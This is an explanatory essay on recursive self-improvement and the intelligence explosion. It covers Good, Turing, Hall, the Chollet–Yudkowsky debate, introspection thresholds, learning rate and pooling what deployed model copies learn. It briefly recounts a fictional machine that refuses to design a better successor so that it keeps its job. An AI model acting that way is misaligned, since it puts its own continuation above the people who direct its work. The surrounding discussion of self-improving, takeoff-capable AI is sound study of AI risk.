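# Recursive self-improvement: whether a general AI could compound its own progress, and the role of its learning rate

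## What the claim says and where it came from

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) improves itself or designs its successor, and the improved system then makes the next round of improvements. The best-known claim about it is that an AI with general intelligence, meaning ability across the whole range of intellectual work, could change its own design and keep the changes that worked. Those changes would supposedly make it better at finding further changes, so it would improve faster each time. The extreme version, in which machines far surpass human ability, is usually called an "intelligence explosion".

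An intelligence explosion requires compounding, in which each improvement speeds up later improvement. A system can be very capable, or even improve quickly, without this. A chess program may beat every human and play no better next year than it does today. If its makers release a stronger version every year, the program improves, perhaps quickly, but the pace depends on the makers and not on how well the program plays.

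### Good's argument

The argument goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) reviewed early research on artificial neural networks for an audience at IBM. Good ended by remarking that once somebody has designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can use it to design a better one, and at this point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He expected the change to be sudden because a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came near a "critical size". The world would therefore pass quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones.

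The version that people still quote came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest takes a single sentence, which unpacks into four premises:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. A machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities therefore surpasses every human at designing machines.
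3. Such a machine can design a machine better than itself, and the new machine is also a better designer. **(This premise carries the compounding.)**
4. The new machine does the same in its turn, and so does each machine after it.

Good concluded from these premises that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

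Premises 1 and 2 almost follow from the definition of the machine. The argument depends mainly on the idea that the product will be better at design than its designer. Good gave no separate argument for this, but a simple one is that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so anything that designs better than people should be able to produce something better than that machine. But those people would probably be a large research community drawing on decades of earlier work, while Good's definition compares the machine with one clever person at a time. A machine could be better than every individual engineer but worse than all of them working together. Running many copies of it might close the gap, if there is enough computing power to do so.

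Even if all four premises are true, an explosion need not follow. Suppose that the first machine has a capability of 100 on some scale, that its successor adds 50 points, the next adds 25, the next 12.5, and so on. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, and the series never ends, yet no machine ever reaches 200. Good's conclusion also requires that the gains do not shrink too quickly and that the rounds do not take ever longer. In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) used "universality" for a hypothetical level of learning ability from which a program could improve itself without limit.

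Good guessed, without offering evidence, how much extra ability more money would buy. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, spending twice as much would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. Good also responded to a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good thought that such a machine could still gradually improve itself beyond recognition "by acquiring new equipment". Both building a successor and altering oneself have counted as self-improvement ever since.

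Good's forecasts of when this would happen were wrong. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, compared them. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year of the intelligence explosion, in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. These misses suggest that Good underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build. They are much weaker evidence against his conditional claim about what would happen once such a machine existed.

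### Turing, Dartmouth and "seed AI"

Before Good, Turing (1950) had imagined machines taking part in their own making. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He also asked whether a machine could be "supercritical", by analogy with a nuclear pile large enough that one incoming neutron starts a disturbance that keeps growing. In a supercritical mind, one idea leads on average to more than one further idea, so the response grows instead of dying away as it would in a subcritical mind. Good's "critical size" draws on much the same analogy.

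The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched artificial intelligence as a field, already included a three-sentence section headed "Self-Improvement". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself and that some existing schemes for doing so deserved further study.

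In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, introduced the term "seed AI" for a system designed from the start to understand and modify itself. He contrasted it with human culture, where knowledge has accumulated faster and faster while the brains producing it have stayed roughly the same. A seed AI would also improve the system that produces the knowledge.

### One round of the loop

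Without the speculation about where it leads, a round of self-improvement has four steps:

1. The system proposes a change to itself or to the design of its successor.
2. It tests the change.
3. It keeps the change if the result is better and discards it otherwise.
4. The improved system goes to work on the next change.

Suppose an AI working on its own training program suggests showing the training examples in a different order. It trains two small models, one with the new order and one with the old, and compares their scores on a set of problems. If the new order gives higher scores, the next full-sized model is trained that way, and that model then looks for another improvement.

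Proposing, testing and selecting are much older than AI. Turing planned to find a good child machine this way, by teaching one, seeing how well it learned, then trying another and seeing whether it was better or worse. He compared this to evolution, with changes to the machine as the mutations and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it. But in his plan a human does the proposing and judging, and doesn't get better at either just because the child machines improve. The process becomes recursive only when the improved machine takes over the experimenter's job.

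Good distinguished learning from "learning of type II". By his definition, an organisation learns if it modifies its procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. In learning of type II, the organisation improves its method of modifying the procedure. For example, a student who corrects mistakes after each test is learning. If the student also finds a better way of studying, that is learning of type II, and it should help with every later test.

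A recent survey puts the same distinction into symbols. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use the word "improver" for whatever mechanism proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, and write one step of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here Xₖ is the thing being modified at version k, Φₖ is the feedback about how well it works, and Iₖ is the improver at that version. Liu and colleagues call the process recursive only if the improver itself changes from version to version. They stress that a series of ever better systems does not show that the process is recursive, since a fixed update strategy can also produce such a series.

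An AI system can try to improve itself or its successors by changing several things. Most leading AI systems of the mid-2020s are built around a large language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Ordinary code around the model, often called a harness, gives it tools, a memory and a way to divide a long job into steps. An AI can rewrite this code without changing the network. It can also change the training method, which adjusts the numbers, or the training data, which can include practice problems it writes for its successor. It can also work on improving chips, a modern counterpart of Good's "new equipment", since better chips let the same methods run faster or on a larger scale.

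Some of these changes help further self-improvement more than others. A training method that uses less compute lets the system test more ideas in every later round, whatever those ideas are about. A harness that makes the system better at answering customers' complaints may not help its next attempt to improve itself.

### One-time speed-up, steady improvement and compounding

If a system starts at a capability level of 100 on an arbitrary scale and every round of improvement takes the same time, its progress could follow three patterns. With steady improvement, each round adds 10 points. With a one-time speed-up, a new tool doubles the gain to 20 points a round at the start, and the gain stays at 20. With compounding, each round adds 10% of the current level, because a better system is better at improving.

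| Level after | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 110 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| One-time speed-up | 120 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 700 |
| Compounding | 110 | 161 | 259 | 673 | 1,745 |

The compounding system does not overtake the one-time speed-up until round 15, and after five rounds it is barely ahead of steady improvement. An observer with a short record, who sees only that progress has become twice as fast, therefore cannot tell whether improvement has started to compound or a useful tool has arrived. To tell them apart, the observer would need to know whether the gain per round keeps growing and whether earlier gains are causing that growth, since more money or staff could produce the same rising curve without any feedback.

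The 10% figure is made up. If good ideas become harder to find, the percentage may fall from round to round and the curve may flatten. If better systems also finish their rounds sooner, the curve plotted against time will be steeper than the table suggests.

### What the term covers now

The leading AI companies define recursive self-improvement differently, according to the ABC News article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Some use the term for any feedback from AI on improving models, while others reserve it for AI that works toward improving models with full autonomy.

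Recursive self-improvement is not new under the broad definition. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out in the same article that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code that produces the next. The narrow definition had not yet been met when the article appeared in September 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its systems as leading part of its research under human supervision. Its competitor OpenAI had just announced an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work, because AI operates much faster than people.

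Aguirre's reason supports a speed-up, but it supports compounding less clearly. A company can replace slow workers with fast ones only once, unless the fast workers produce still faster or better ones.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to the word "self". Salvaggio observes that people now apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to AI's growing capacity to write code without supervision, and asks what the "self" is supposed to be. When engineers choose the goals, review the code and pay for the computers, the whole company is arguably improving itself, with its models as one part.

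The range from assistance to autonomy describes how much of the work people still do, not whether the gains compound. A fully autonomous system could add the same 10 points each round indefinitely, while progress in a laboratory full of people could compound if each model made them productive enough that the next one came sooner or was a larger advance.

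## Why general intelligence is supposed to make the difference

Programs that improve themselves already exist, and they usually stop improving quite soon. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If someone runs the compiler on its own code, the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second another 3%, and after a few more passes nothing changes.

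The compiler gets faster without getting better at optimising. It applies a fixed set of tricks, such as removing calculations whose results the program never uses. Once it has applied all of them to itself, the faster version has the same tricks and nothing left to use them on. It would need a new trick to improve further, and a compiler can't invent one.

Generality matters to the argument because it supposedly lets a system look for a different kind of improvement when one kind runs out. If a general AI could no longer speed up its code, it could look for faults in its training data, borrow a method from statistics or design a better chip, and any of these might make new changes possible. This explains why a general system might not stall where the compiler does. It doesn't yet explain why the improvements should never run out, or why they should come faster and faster.

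### The bootstrap fallacy

By 2007 critics were calling the belief that a machine could improve itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy", because decades of learning programs had improved for a while and then stalled at a disappointingly low level. Hall accepted that the critics were right about many specific programs, but asked whether they had to be right about every possible program. He framed this as the question of whether universality exists and whether people have it.

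Hall distinguished universality from both human-level intelligence and speed. People might one day build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that machine might build another equal, without either being able to build a more intelligent one. He calculated that if computers kept improving at their historical pace, then ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would work 1,000 times as fast as a person, reading a book in one second and taking a college course in ten minutes. But it still couldn't grasp an idea that was beyond the slower version.

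One argument against universality is that no known mind has improved itself at an ever faster rate. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but each species has a ceiling, and chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI. People learn rapidly as children and then level off. Those who believe in universality therefore have to explain how it could work. But the argument doesn't rule out universality, because all these minds may fall below the necessary level.

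Hall drew another argument from the record of AI research. Programs that learned from experience could do so only within a predefined area, while programs with a wider range "learned" only what people programmed into them. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but they eventually stalled too. Large language models have since overcome this limit, as training on general text gives a single model some ability in law, medicine and programming. The record therefore no longer suggests that general learning is out of reach, but it is still discouraging about self-improvement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews recent systems and finds that most loops in which language models improve themselves without outside help level off quickly.

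### Inductive bias

The third argument is theoretical. Every learner needs an inductive bias, meaning assumptions about what kind of pattern to expect, because past data alone never determine what comes next. Yudkowsky illustrates this with coin flips in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. One rule always predicts heads with a probability of 73%. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, assumes only that the coin has some fixed tendency and estimates it from the flips so far. After M heads and N tails, it gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

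(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The table shows the chance of heads predicted by these rules and two others after 100 typical flips from each of three sources.

| Rule | Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | Strict alternation, with heads due next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every sequence as equally likely | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always predict 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
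| Laplace's rule | 73% | 8% | 50% |
| Laplace's rule plus a search for repeating patterns | about 73% | about 8% | close to 100% |

The rule with 73% built in is right from the first flip of the first coin, while Laplace's rule may need a couple of hundred flips to reach the same answer. On the second coin, the built-in assumption makes the rule's predictions worse, and no amount of data can correct them. Having no assumptions is no better, since the rule in the top row would still predict 50% after a thousand heads in a row.

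A learner with a stronger bias learns faster, but over a narrower range. It is also more likely to get stuck at a local maximum, a solution that no small change can improve even though a much better one exists elsewhere. Critics of universality generalise from this trade-off and conclude that any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited, so universal learners are impossible.

The trade-off is real, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. In the coin example, Laplace's rule needs at most a few hundred extra flips, and it handles every coin with a fixed tendency. Harder problems may require far more extra data, perhaps too much to be practical, depending on the problem and the learner.

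Hall's own reply was that even if each scientist is stuck with one bias, often a wrong one, a community can try many and eventually find some that fit. He mentions Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift against the prevailing view in geology. This reply requires a varied community. A thousand copies of one AI model have had the same training, so they may have the same blind spots and get stuck in the same place.

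### Arguments for universality

Hall also collected several arguments on the other side. The most mathematical concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. It can detect any regularity that a program can generate. No computer can carry it out exactly, but it can seemingly be approximated ever more closely, so Hall concluded that no theorem could limit learning to a fixed level. This counts against a proof that universality is impossible, but the approximations may need impractical amounts of computing power, and the mathematics does not guarantee that a program could find the next one by itself.

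Evolution is an actual example of open-ended search. Each new structure creates more possible combinations to search through, so evolution "should have run out of steam" with single-celled life, as AM did. It didn't, so Hall inferred that some technique, which programmers might be able to copy, keeps the search manageable as complexity grows. The inference is reasonable, but evolution is poor evidence for rapid improvement because it took billions of years.

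Another argument compares people with chimpanzees. The two species have almost the same genes, yet chimpanzees are endangered and people live all over the planet. Hall calculated that about as many people are born every eight hours as there are chimpanzees alive. He thought that so large a gap required a difference in kind, and that an unlimited ability to learn would explain it. A limited ability combined with language would also explain it, because language lets each generation start from what the previous one knew. The comparison does show that a modest change to a brain can have enormous consequences.

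Hall found the argument from the scientific community the most compelling. A single scientist has a limited memory and eventually dies, while the community has no obvious limit on what it can learn. It has even overcome human intuition, for instance by showing that the ground is part of a moving planet. If people can build one AI at human level, they can build enough of them to emulate the scientific community, and that community would be universal even if none of its members were.

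The argument from science is the best of these because it rests on a real example of something that keeps learning. But science may still have a limit that it hasn't reached in a few centuries. It also hasn't improved the brains that produce it, whereas a seed AI would improve itself.

Hall concluded that universality is possible and that the scientific community is an example of it. He suspected that the average individual falls just short, and wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would only get a lot of work done while one with an IQ of 140 would take off, meaning that it would rapidly improve itself. Unlimited improvement would therefore require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. Hall expected this to make any takeoff slower than others feared. People need about a decade to become expert in a field, scientific communities need longer to develop a theory,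 and the first software based on that theory would be incomplete and full of bugs.

The community requirement would probably delay self-improvement less than Hall thought, because software can be copied instantly, as Yampolskiy points out. Copies of an AI research scientist wouldn't need to be trained separately, though building the first one could still take as long as Hall expected.

### Chollet's objections and Yudkowsky's replies

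François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural network library, rejected the whole idea in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky replied passage by passage in a piece published by MIRI.

Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. He argued that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. Yudkowsky answered that "all possible problems" includes worlds without any regularity, where the past is no guide to the future, and that nobody lives in such a world. People can walk on the Moon, though their brains didn't evolve for it, because the same regularities hold there as on Earth. Yudkowsky is right, because an AI that designs AIs only has to work in this universe.

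Chollet argued more convincingly that intelligence depends on its situation. A mind needs a body, an upbringing and a culture. Children who grow up in the wild never fully acquire language, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had little to learn from. A better brain in the same surroundings might therefore achieve little more, just as a faster conveyor belt alone doesn't speed up a factory. Yudkowsky accepted that every mind needs some experience but saw no reason to assume that it needs a lot. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and within three days surpassed everything people had learned about the game.

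AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do without much human knowledge. But Go is unusually favourable, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and always determine who has won. An AI that redesigns itself has to build and test the new version to find out whether it is better. Learning Go and learning to reason well therefore differ sharply in how easy feedback is to get and how good it is, though Yudkowsky saw no sharp distinction between them. His reply refutes the claim that a mind's surroundings must hold it back, but it doesn't establish how much they would.

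Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have much the same design and size. Einstein's was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster, so the most intelligent people don't show us the limits of intelligence, just as the smartest chimpanzee doesn't show that nobody will ever build a rocket. This is a good answer, but it gives no estimate of what a much larger or faster mind would achieve. The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a middle position in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), agreeing that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence but arguing that simulating a large population of average people at high speed would accelerate science.

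Chollet also argued that no individual could build a human-level AI. Only civilisation can, with its books, computers and billions of brains, so a superhuman AI would be no more able to build its own superior than a single person is. Yudkowsky replied with more examples from games. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the best that human civilisation had to offer, and the world champion Garry Kasparov once defeated thousands of people who were coordinating their moves online. But chess may be a poor model of research, where people can divide up the work far more easily. Hall's community of AIs is a better answer. If many AIs can work together, Chollet's point means that self-improvement would require more, but not that it is impossible.

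The hardest disagreement to settle is about science. Chollet regards science as a system that already improves itself, since it produces computers and the internet, which in turn help scientists, yet he sees no explosion. In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, a later interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he cited work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the importance of major discoveries from the past century or more. The ratings showed a flat rate of progress, while the number of scientists and the money they spent grew exponentially. Chollet blames what he calls exponential friction, in which each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, larger communities are harder to coordinate, and the cheap experiments have already been done. He added that this was his intuition, not a proof.

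Yudkowsky thought a graph of world GDP was enough to refute the claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially. But GDP also rises when there are more workers and machines. Economists try to remove this effect by measuring total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found strong evidence that this productivity grows by steady additions and not by a steady percentage, which favours Chollet. However, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) looked at a longer period and found that the additions became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Productivity since 1650 therefore looks like a few straight lines, each steeper than the last, which fits neither a constant exponential nor Chollet's single straight line.

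Yudkowsky largely conceded that recent science has been linear, but he blamed human bureaucracies and the fact that every newborn has to start learning from scratch. An AI can copy what another AI has learned, so it would avoid some of Chollet's friction, though not the cost of expensive experiments. Linear progress from exponentially growing effort also doesn't rule out an explosion if AI can supply the effort. Making AI researchers cheaper immediately increases their number, while scientific discoveries affect the number of human scientists only slowly and indirectly.

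On balance, Yudkowsky refuted the claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible, and Chollet gave good reasons to doubt that one would follow automatically. The friction argument continues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, which accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Chollet has since co-founded a lab, Ndea. According to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*, he sees a small but real chance of creating AI that keeps improving "with no bottlenecks in sight". That is hard to reconcile with his view that removing one bottleneck always exposes another, although steady improvement without bottlenecks would not be an explosion.

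### A threshold of self-reference

Another proposal is that a system needs a usable description of itself as well as generality. The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s studied how a machine could build a copy of itself. He believed that machines below a critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while larger ones can build machines that are equally or more complex. His self-copying machine carries a blueprint and uses it twice, first as instructions for building the new machine and then as a text to copy into it. The blueprint therefore doesn't have to contain a blueprint of itself, which would need to contain another, and so on forever.

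Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improving AI has a similar threshold, which they call introspection. By this they mean a system's ability to simulate its own operation and use the result to decide what to change, with no implication of consciousness. They write one round as

x′ = M(V(f_T(x)))

Here x is the program's own code, f_T simulates that code for at most T steps, V evaluates the simulation, and M uses the evaluation to produce the modified code x′. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can apply these steps to its own code. The conjecture is that only systems with this structure can sustain recursive self-modification.

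Zhang and colleagues prove part of this. A program that can rewrite any chosen region of its code while leaving the rest unchanged must be able to reproduce all of its code, since otherwise it couldn't preserve the parts it isn't changing. But a finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself plus anything else. The program must therefore store a description of its working part and have machinery for expanding that description, much as von Neumann's machine does.

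The proof assumes that the program receives no part of its own code from outside and that it computes every change itself. The first assumption rarely holds in practice. An AI company stores its model and training code as files and could give an AI access to them. Such a system could still improve even if, as Zhang and colleagues reply, it depends on outside support and is not fully autonomous. A system could also train a better successor without being able to rewrite every part of itself, just as people build AI without a complete description of the human brain.

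Zhang and colleagues prove that an introspective program could eventually turn itself into any other program, but in their proof the program can accept every change, good or bad. A system could therefore cross their threshold and get worse. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed other researchers' findings about language models rather than running their own experiments. The findings are mixed. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests some access to its own workings. Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on their knowledge of grammar and found no such advantage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection", a patchy and unreliable form of self-knowledge.

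This fits their conjecture, because current models also tend to stop improving without outside help. But there are other explanations, including poor feedback and the damage that training on its own output can do to a model. A direct test would give otherwise similar systems different degrees of self-knowledge and compare how long they keep improving. For now the threshold is an interesting hypothesis with little support, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would be sharp or gradual.

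### Programmers before truck drivers

Hall expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field in 2007. Programming came earlier in the order than he expected. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes chatbots that supplied short pieces of code from 2023 and agents that could write entire files by 2025–2026. According to Salvaggio, the company claimed in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of its merged code.

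AI became useful for building AI while it was still worse than people at many other things. This removes one of Hall's reasons for expecting a slow takeoff. He imagined that AI would reach human level in ordinary jobs first and then have to work its way up to research.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* starts from AI that can fully automate AI development, which is a much narrower requirement than universality. Such a system wouldn't need unrelated skills such as driving a truck, and it could cause dramatic changes even if its improvement eventually reached a limit. But it would have to do every essential part of AI development, including deciding which ideas are worth trying, and a program can write most of a company's code without being able to do that.

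## What "learning rate" means and why it may matter most

In the debate about self-improvement, a system's learning rate is how fast it turns experience and effort into new ability. Two equally general systems can have very different learning rates. One may learn a new programming language from a short manual, while the other needs a million example programs to reach the same standard.

Engineers also use "learning rate" for a setting in neural-network training that controls how far the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, move after each batch of examples. Increasing this step size doesn't produce a better learner, and increasing it too much can ruin the training.

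The learning rate in the wider sense may matter more than a system's starting capability, because a system that learned faster after each round would compound its gains.

### Skill per unit of information

Chollet doubts that intelligence will explode, but his definition of it suits the question well. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. Simplified, his formula is

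intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

The full version also weights each task by its value and each possible course of training by its probability. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts. Experience is the information it receives afterwards that is both relevant and new to it. If a fast learner masters a task after 10 steps of a lesson and a slow learner needs 100 steps of the same lesson, their experience covers 10 and 100 steps respectively.

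Generalisation difficulty is how far a system must go beyond the simplest rule that fits its training. Suppose a program is trained on two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it gives the wrong label for a third point, −0.1, which is "true". A program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one is longer, but it gets the third point right.

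As a made-up example of the whole formula, suppose two systems each start with prior knowledge of 0.2 and reach the same skill on the same task. The first needs 0.8 units of experience, while the second needs 1.8 because it has to see much of the material again. Prior knowledge plus experience comes to 1 for the first system and 2 for the second, so the first counts as twice as intelligent on that task.

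Chollet attributes skill to the finished program and intelligence to the system that produced it, which matches the distinction between capability level and learning rate. But his formula describes a learner's intelligence at one moment, while recursive self-improvement requires that intelligence to rise from round to round. The formula is also hard to apply, because nobody can fully measure what a system already knows. Chollet therefore recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, on the same tasks and at the same final level of skill.

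### Examples, hours and memory

Chollet's formula measures sample efficiency, meaning how few examples or trials a system needs. He treats efficiency in time, computation and energy separately. A system that needs far more examples than another can still learn as quickly if it can practise in many places at once. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of experience with the physical world. But a fleet of 1,000 cars collects 20,000 hours of driving in 20 hours.

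Chollet's formula does not measure whether a system retains what it learned from previous tasks, because in his set-up the system starts every task with a blank state. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, its host Dwarkesh Patel describes writing an essay with a language model, paragraph by paragraph. The model's first suggestions were bad. After he had rewritten just a few paragraphs himself, it learned enough from those examples to make good suggestions, but it had lost this grasp of his style by the end of the session.

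A self-improving system would benefit from all three. Sample efficiency matters most when each trial is expensive, as it is when testing a new AI design. Learning in fewer hours means the next round can start sooner. Without retention, the system would have to relearn the same lessons every round.

### A head start against a rising learning rate

Suppose learner A starts at a capability level of 100 and gains 10 points a month. Learner B starts at 10 and gains 1 point in its first month, but its monthly gain grows by 20% each month. Learner C starts exactly like B, except that its 20% growth rate shrinks by a tenth every month, to 18%, then 16.2%, and so on.

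After n months, A has reached 100 + 10n and B has reached 5 + 5 × 1.2ⁿ.

| Level after | 0 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 100 | 160 | 220 | 340 | 460 |
| Learner B | 10 | 20 | 50 | 402 | 3,549 |
| Learner C | 10 | 19 | 37 | 95 | 169 |

B gains more than A each month from month 14 onwards, but it doesn't catch up until month 23. C never catches A. Its monthly gain levels off near 6.7, below A's 10, so it falls further behind every month.

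C's learning rate never stops rising, but it rises by less and less, and the total increase is too small for C to overtake A. If A gained only 5 points a month, C would eventually overtake it. A rising learning rate therefore makes up for a head start only if it rises well past the leader's. After six months, B and C look almost the same.

### How far models lag behind people

Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in around 200 million tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) by adulthood. The most advanced models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the person's total, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times.

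People do start with the results of billions of years of evolution, but Patel argues that the human genome is too small to store anything like a trained network. It holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model takes up terabytes. Evolution may still have found a very good procedure for learning. Patel adds that the images and sounds children take in could add tens of billions of tokens, but that people who are blind or deaf miss much of this and are no less intelligent.

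Bigger models need fewer examples, so perhaps size alone could close the gap. Patel argues that it can't, using the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers fitted to the results of many training runs:

L = E + a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Making the model infinitely large would remove only the middle term. When model size and data are balanced most efficiently, the last two terms are of similar size, so removing the middle one lets the last nearly double without changing the error. Because β is only about 0.28, this cuts the data needed by roughly nine-tenths, or a factor of ten, which is small compared with a gap of 50,000.

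These figures probably overstate the gap, because they don't compare equal skill on equal tasks, as Chollet's rule requires. A model trained on trillions of tokens gains some knowledge of law, medicine and dozens of languages, a range no person has. Patel's better evidence is about the training for specific skills that follows this general training. AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading rules, while an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. The model may then attempt each practice problem hundreds or thousands of times.

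Despite years of rapid progress, it is unclear whether sample efficiency has been rising. Patel thinks the gains have come mainly from more and better data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which is far more optimistic about self-improvement, also leaves open how much the sample efficiency of training has increased. Today's models therefore look more like learner A than learner B. They are very capable and improve quickly, but much of the improvement comes from additional data and computing power, and nobody has shown that the models are becoming much better learners.

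Models can still be useful despite this. A company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so a training process that would be absurd for one human student can be profitable.

### Pooling what many copies learn

Even a slow learner might advance quickly if thousands of copies learned different things and shared them. Patel calls the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Copies of one AI would learn on the job throughout the economy, as people do, but unlike people they could merge what they had learned. A thousand copies working for one month would collect 83 years of experience. Patel thinks such an AI might soon become superintelligent in practice, even if nobody improved its learning algorithm further.

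Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a related argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He objected to picturing general AI as a finished mind that can do every job. By that standard, he said, people aren't generally intelligent either, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He imagined releasing something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, raised the idea of merging the copies. When he asked whether an intelligence explosion would follow, Sutskever said only that very rapid economic growth was possible and that its speed was hard to predict, because the world is big and its parts move at different speeds.

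Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, passes on a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge for how the merging might work. With some details filled in, it would go like this:

1. A company sends copies of a central model to different workplaces.
2. Each copy adjusts its own weights as it learns the job.
3. The company collects examples of the copies' work and trains the central model to reproduce them, a technique called distillation.
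4. New copies of the central model replace the old ones, so that each starts with what all the others learned.

If the company stops after step 2, it has many specialists but hasn't pooled their experience. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* says that combining the separate versions may be harder than updating each one, but predicts that researchers will manage it in time.

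The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores what it has learned across shared weights, so changing them for a new task can destroy an old skill. This could disrupt step 2, when a copy that has learned accounting becomes worse at writing, and step 3, when lessons from thousands of jobs have to share the same weights. Some lessons may also conflict, since the right way to file a report in one firm can be wrong in another.

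Feedback is another obstacle, because a consultant may not learn for years whether the advice was good, and a satisfied client doesn't prove that it was. In a comment on Patel's 2025 essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. AIs are worse at judging their own work, especially once they are trained to score well by their own judgement, and they also learn less from each correction. Greenblatt thinks these are differences of degree and are already shrinking. If he is right, merging doesn't need a wholly new kind of learning, but a central model that pools thousands of mistaken judgements could still quickly learn the wrong things.

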